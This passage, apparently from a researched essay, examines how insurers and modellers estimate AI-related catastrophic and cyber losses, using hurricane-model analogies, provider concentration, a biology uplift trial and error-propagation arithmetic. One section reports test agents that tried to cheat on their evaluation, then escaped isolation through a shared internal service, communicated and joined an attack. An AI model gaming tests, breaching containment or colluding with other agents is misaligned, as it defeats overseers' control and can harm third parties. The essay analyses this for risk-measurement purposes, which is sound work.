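Murray and colleagues set out to model misuse by people, and they warn that entirely novel threats need a different method. The omission would mislead only someone who thought the nine scenarios covered all of AI's cyber risk. The incident does fit in Laux and colleagues' third family, but they published after it happened. Any such list depends on who draws it up, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the categories in broad surveys of catastrophic AI risk as "fairly subjective".

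Some earlier evidence suggested that AI systems might do this. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and OpenAI notes that AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well. Nobody could have estimated the frequency of a break-in from that history, but it was enough to justify including one in a model at a low frequency.

The incident also resembles the failure of the New Orleans levees. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most tests, from one another. Both barriers depended on the same internal service, which supplied software, and the agents found ways to use it to communicate and to reach the internet. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack.

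Communication between agents can sharply raise the average number that escape. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. On average one escapes, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the first to escape can tell the others how, all 1,000 escape whenever one does, so the average rises from one to 632. A modeller who measured each agent's 0.1% chance correctly, but in isolation, would miss this increase.

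Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that the barriers were weak. One internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, and the agents regained access within days.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so it is unclear how far the incident applies to AI systems in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but outsiders have not confirmed this. Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. Nobody seems to have published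 a figure for the loss either, so the incident is evidence about the event set but not about the accuracy of any loss estimate.

### Many customers of one provider

Laux and colleagues point out that thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of AI models. A flaw or outage in one of them could affect many companies at once, much as the shutdown of the Naka chip plant halted production at carmakers on other continents.

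Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI provider fails. The average annual loss is $10 million. If every company has a different provider and the failures are independent, the insurer's 100-year loss is about $18 million. If 400 of the companies share one provider, the average is still $10 million, but the 100-year loss is about $400 million.

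A provider's service can also stop without a technical failure. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 three days after releasing it, then brought it back on 1 July after negotiations with the US government. Laux and colleagues call this the first time the government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. An insurer that modelled only outages and attacks would have left out government intervention.

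The insurer in the example knows that 400 customers share a provider, but real insurers know much less. According to Laux and colleagues, an external scan can show that a company uses a particular model but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A company that drafts emails with the model may hardly notice an outage, while one that processes orders with it may have to close. Insurers can ask customers, but companies change how they use AI so quickly that the answers soon go out of date.

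### Fast progress on tests, little help in the laboratory

AI systems also improve faster than loss records accumulate. Murray and colleagues report that a leading model solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024, and they used 55% as the state-of-the-art score in October 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

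Averaging past claims, as insurers did before Hurricane Andrew, would badly underestimate future losses if losses grew at anything like this speed. For example, if losses doubled every year, from $1 million to $16 million over five years, the average would be $6.2 million. The next year's loss would be $32 million, about five times as much.

All this suggests that estimates of AI risk will be too low. But the best-documented test of such an estimate found the opposite.

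In early 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this help carried over to a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use leading AI models and one that could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modeling part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the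 76 without it.

The researchers had assumed much higher success rates when they planned the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues also surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

| | Assumed in planning | Forecast in the survey | Observed | Observed divided by forecast |
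|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks with AI | 40.4% | 27.0% | 5.2% | 0.19 |
| Completed them with the internet only | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.6% | 0.55 |
| First rate divided by second | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The forecast success rate for people with AI was five times the observed rate. None of the 14 post-event estimates for hurricanes, earthquakes and fires was off by as large a factor, although forecasting success rates differs from estimating dollar losses. With only four successes, the true rate is uncertain, but the top of its 95% confidence interval is about 13%, less than half the forecast.

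The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives beginners no help. So few people succeeded in either group that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

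The result may not hold for later models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

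Experts can underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and still overestimate what a test score means in practice. The second mistake is more relevant to the SaferAI model, in which experts estimate what a given benchmark score means for attackers. That mistake may be smaller for hacking than for biology, because a hacking benchmark resembles real hacking more than a written question resembles laboratory work. Nobody has run a comparable trial for any of the nine scenarios, so we don't know whether the experts' estimates are too high or too low.

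### How uncertainty grows when four factors are multiplied

Suppose experts estimate that a type of attack has 100 attackers who each try ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. Multiplying these estimates gives $10 million of damage a year. Suppose also that, for each of the four numbers, the experts are 90% confident that the true value is between a third of their estimate and three times it.

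If the four errors are independent, some will probably cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is uncertain by:

3^√4 = 3² = 9

If the errors always go in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the total is uncertain by:

3⁴ = 81

The table assumes that the logarithms of the factors are normally distributed. The middle row uses a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors.

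| Errors in the four factors | Uncertainty either way | 90% range ($ million) | Mean annual loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9-fold | 1.1–90 | 24 |
| Partly correlated | 32-fold | 0.3–320 | 93 |
| Fully correlated | 81-fold | 0.1–810 | 355 |

The best guess for every factor is the same in all three rows, but the mean loss rises from $24 million to $355 million.

Some correlation is likely, since experts judge all four factors from the same benchmarks. If a benchmark exaggerates how useful AI is to a real attacker, experts will probably overestimate the number of attackers, the attempts and the chance of success together. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the factors in each simulation run from one expert, so an expert who expects a lot from AI raises every factor at once. But this doesn't capture a mistake that all nine experts share.

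Better estimates of each factor would help a great deal. The early estimates for natural catastrophes had a multiplicative spread of about 1.45. If each of the four factors had that spread, the spread of their product would be 2.1 with independent errors and 4.4 with fully correlated ones. A four-factor model can therefore have a wider error than a hurricane estimate even if the estimate of each factor is just as good.

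### Whether the estimates can rank risks

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that the estimates can still help set priorities, and that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Reinsurers defended the early hurricane models in a similar way.

As with those models, the ranking is reliable only if the errors are much the same for every risk. Suppose a model puts one scenario at $40 million a year and another at $10 million, and each estimate is independently uncertain by a factor of nine, as in the first row of the table. The second scenario then has a 23% chance of being the larger. The ranking is still better than guessing, but it is a weak reason to move most of a budget from one risk to the other.

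The SaferAI results also show how an estimation method can distort a ranking. Current AI increased the total risk in seven scenarios but reduced it in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think one reason is that the language model gave narrower ranges than the original data. They calculate the mean of a quantity as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

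If the lowest, most likely and highest values are $0, $10 million and $100 million, the mean is $23 million. If the language model keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $5–20 million, the mean falls by about half, to $11 million. This effect would have partly misled an insurer that read the two reductions as good news about AI.

More ambitiously, Murray and colleagues hope that regulators can eventually set legal limits on risk, stated as an amount of expected harm. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most $50 million a year in expected harm. In the table above, the system would pass if the errors were independent and fail if they were even partly correlated, although the experts' best guesses are the same in each case. Until someone can measure the correlation, such a limit would look far more objective than it is.

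The list of events may be the more useful part of these models for insurers. As with terrorism, an insurer can limit what it would lose in a given event without knowing how likely the event is. For example, it could cap the total cover it sells to customers of any one AI provider. The cap would limit its losses whether the provider failed because of an attack, a flaw or a government order. The insurer would first have to find out which customers depend on that provider.

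### Data that could test the models

Some of these estimates could be tested much sooner than an estimate of a 200-year hurricane loss. The best guesses in the four-factor example imply 20 successful attacks a year. If the true rate were 60, one year of complete records would almost certainly show it. Modellers would have to publish a forecast for each factor beforehand and leave it unchanged, just as the offering documents of catastrophe bonds put expected losses on record in advance.

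Complete records are hard to get. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their failures, and that victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Public data on AI failures has similar gaps. The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, and TIME reports that journalists cover only some incidents. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR calls on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers.

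Those logs should include near misses and the number of times each system ran, because ten escapes in a thousand runs is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Companies can repeat a containment test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a hurricane. If no agent escapes in 10,000 independent runs, the chance of escape per run is probably below 0.03%. But if all the runs depend on the same service, companies learn little from the test about what happens once an agent finds a flaw in that service, so they also need to test what agents can do together.

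Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can test the link between benchmarks and real ability. GovAI recommends running them about every six months, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, not cost. Each trial should come with recorded forecasts, because repeatedly comparing forecasts with results would show whether experts usually overestimate the help that AI gives or did so only once. Trials can measure only systems that already exist, and Murray and colleagues point out that nobody could run a realistic trial of state espionage.

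Insurers could start with exposure data, the part of the model that depends least on forecasting. They could record which AI provider each customer uses, for what work, and how long the customer could operate without it. A customer's use of AI can change between renewals, unlike the building locations that insurers began to collect after Hurricane Andrew. Laux and colleagues expect that insurers will eventually need to observe customers' systems more often, with the customers' consent.
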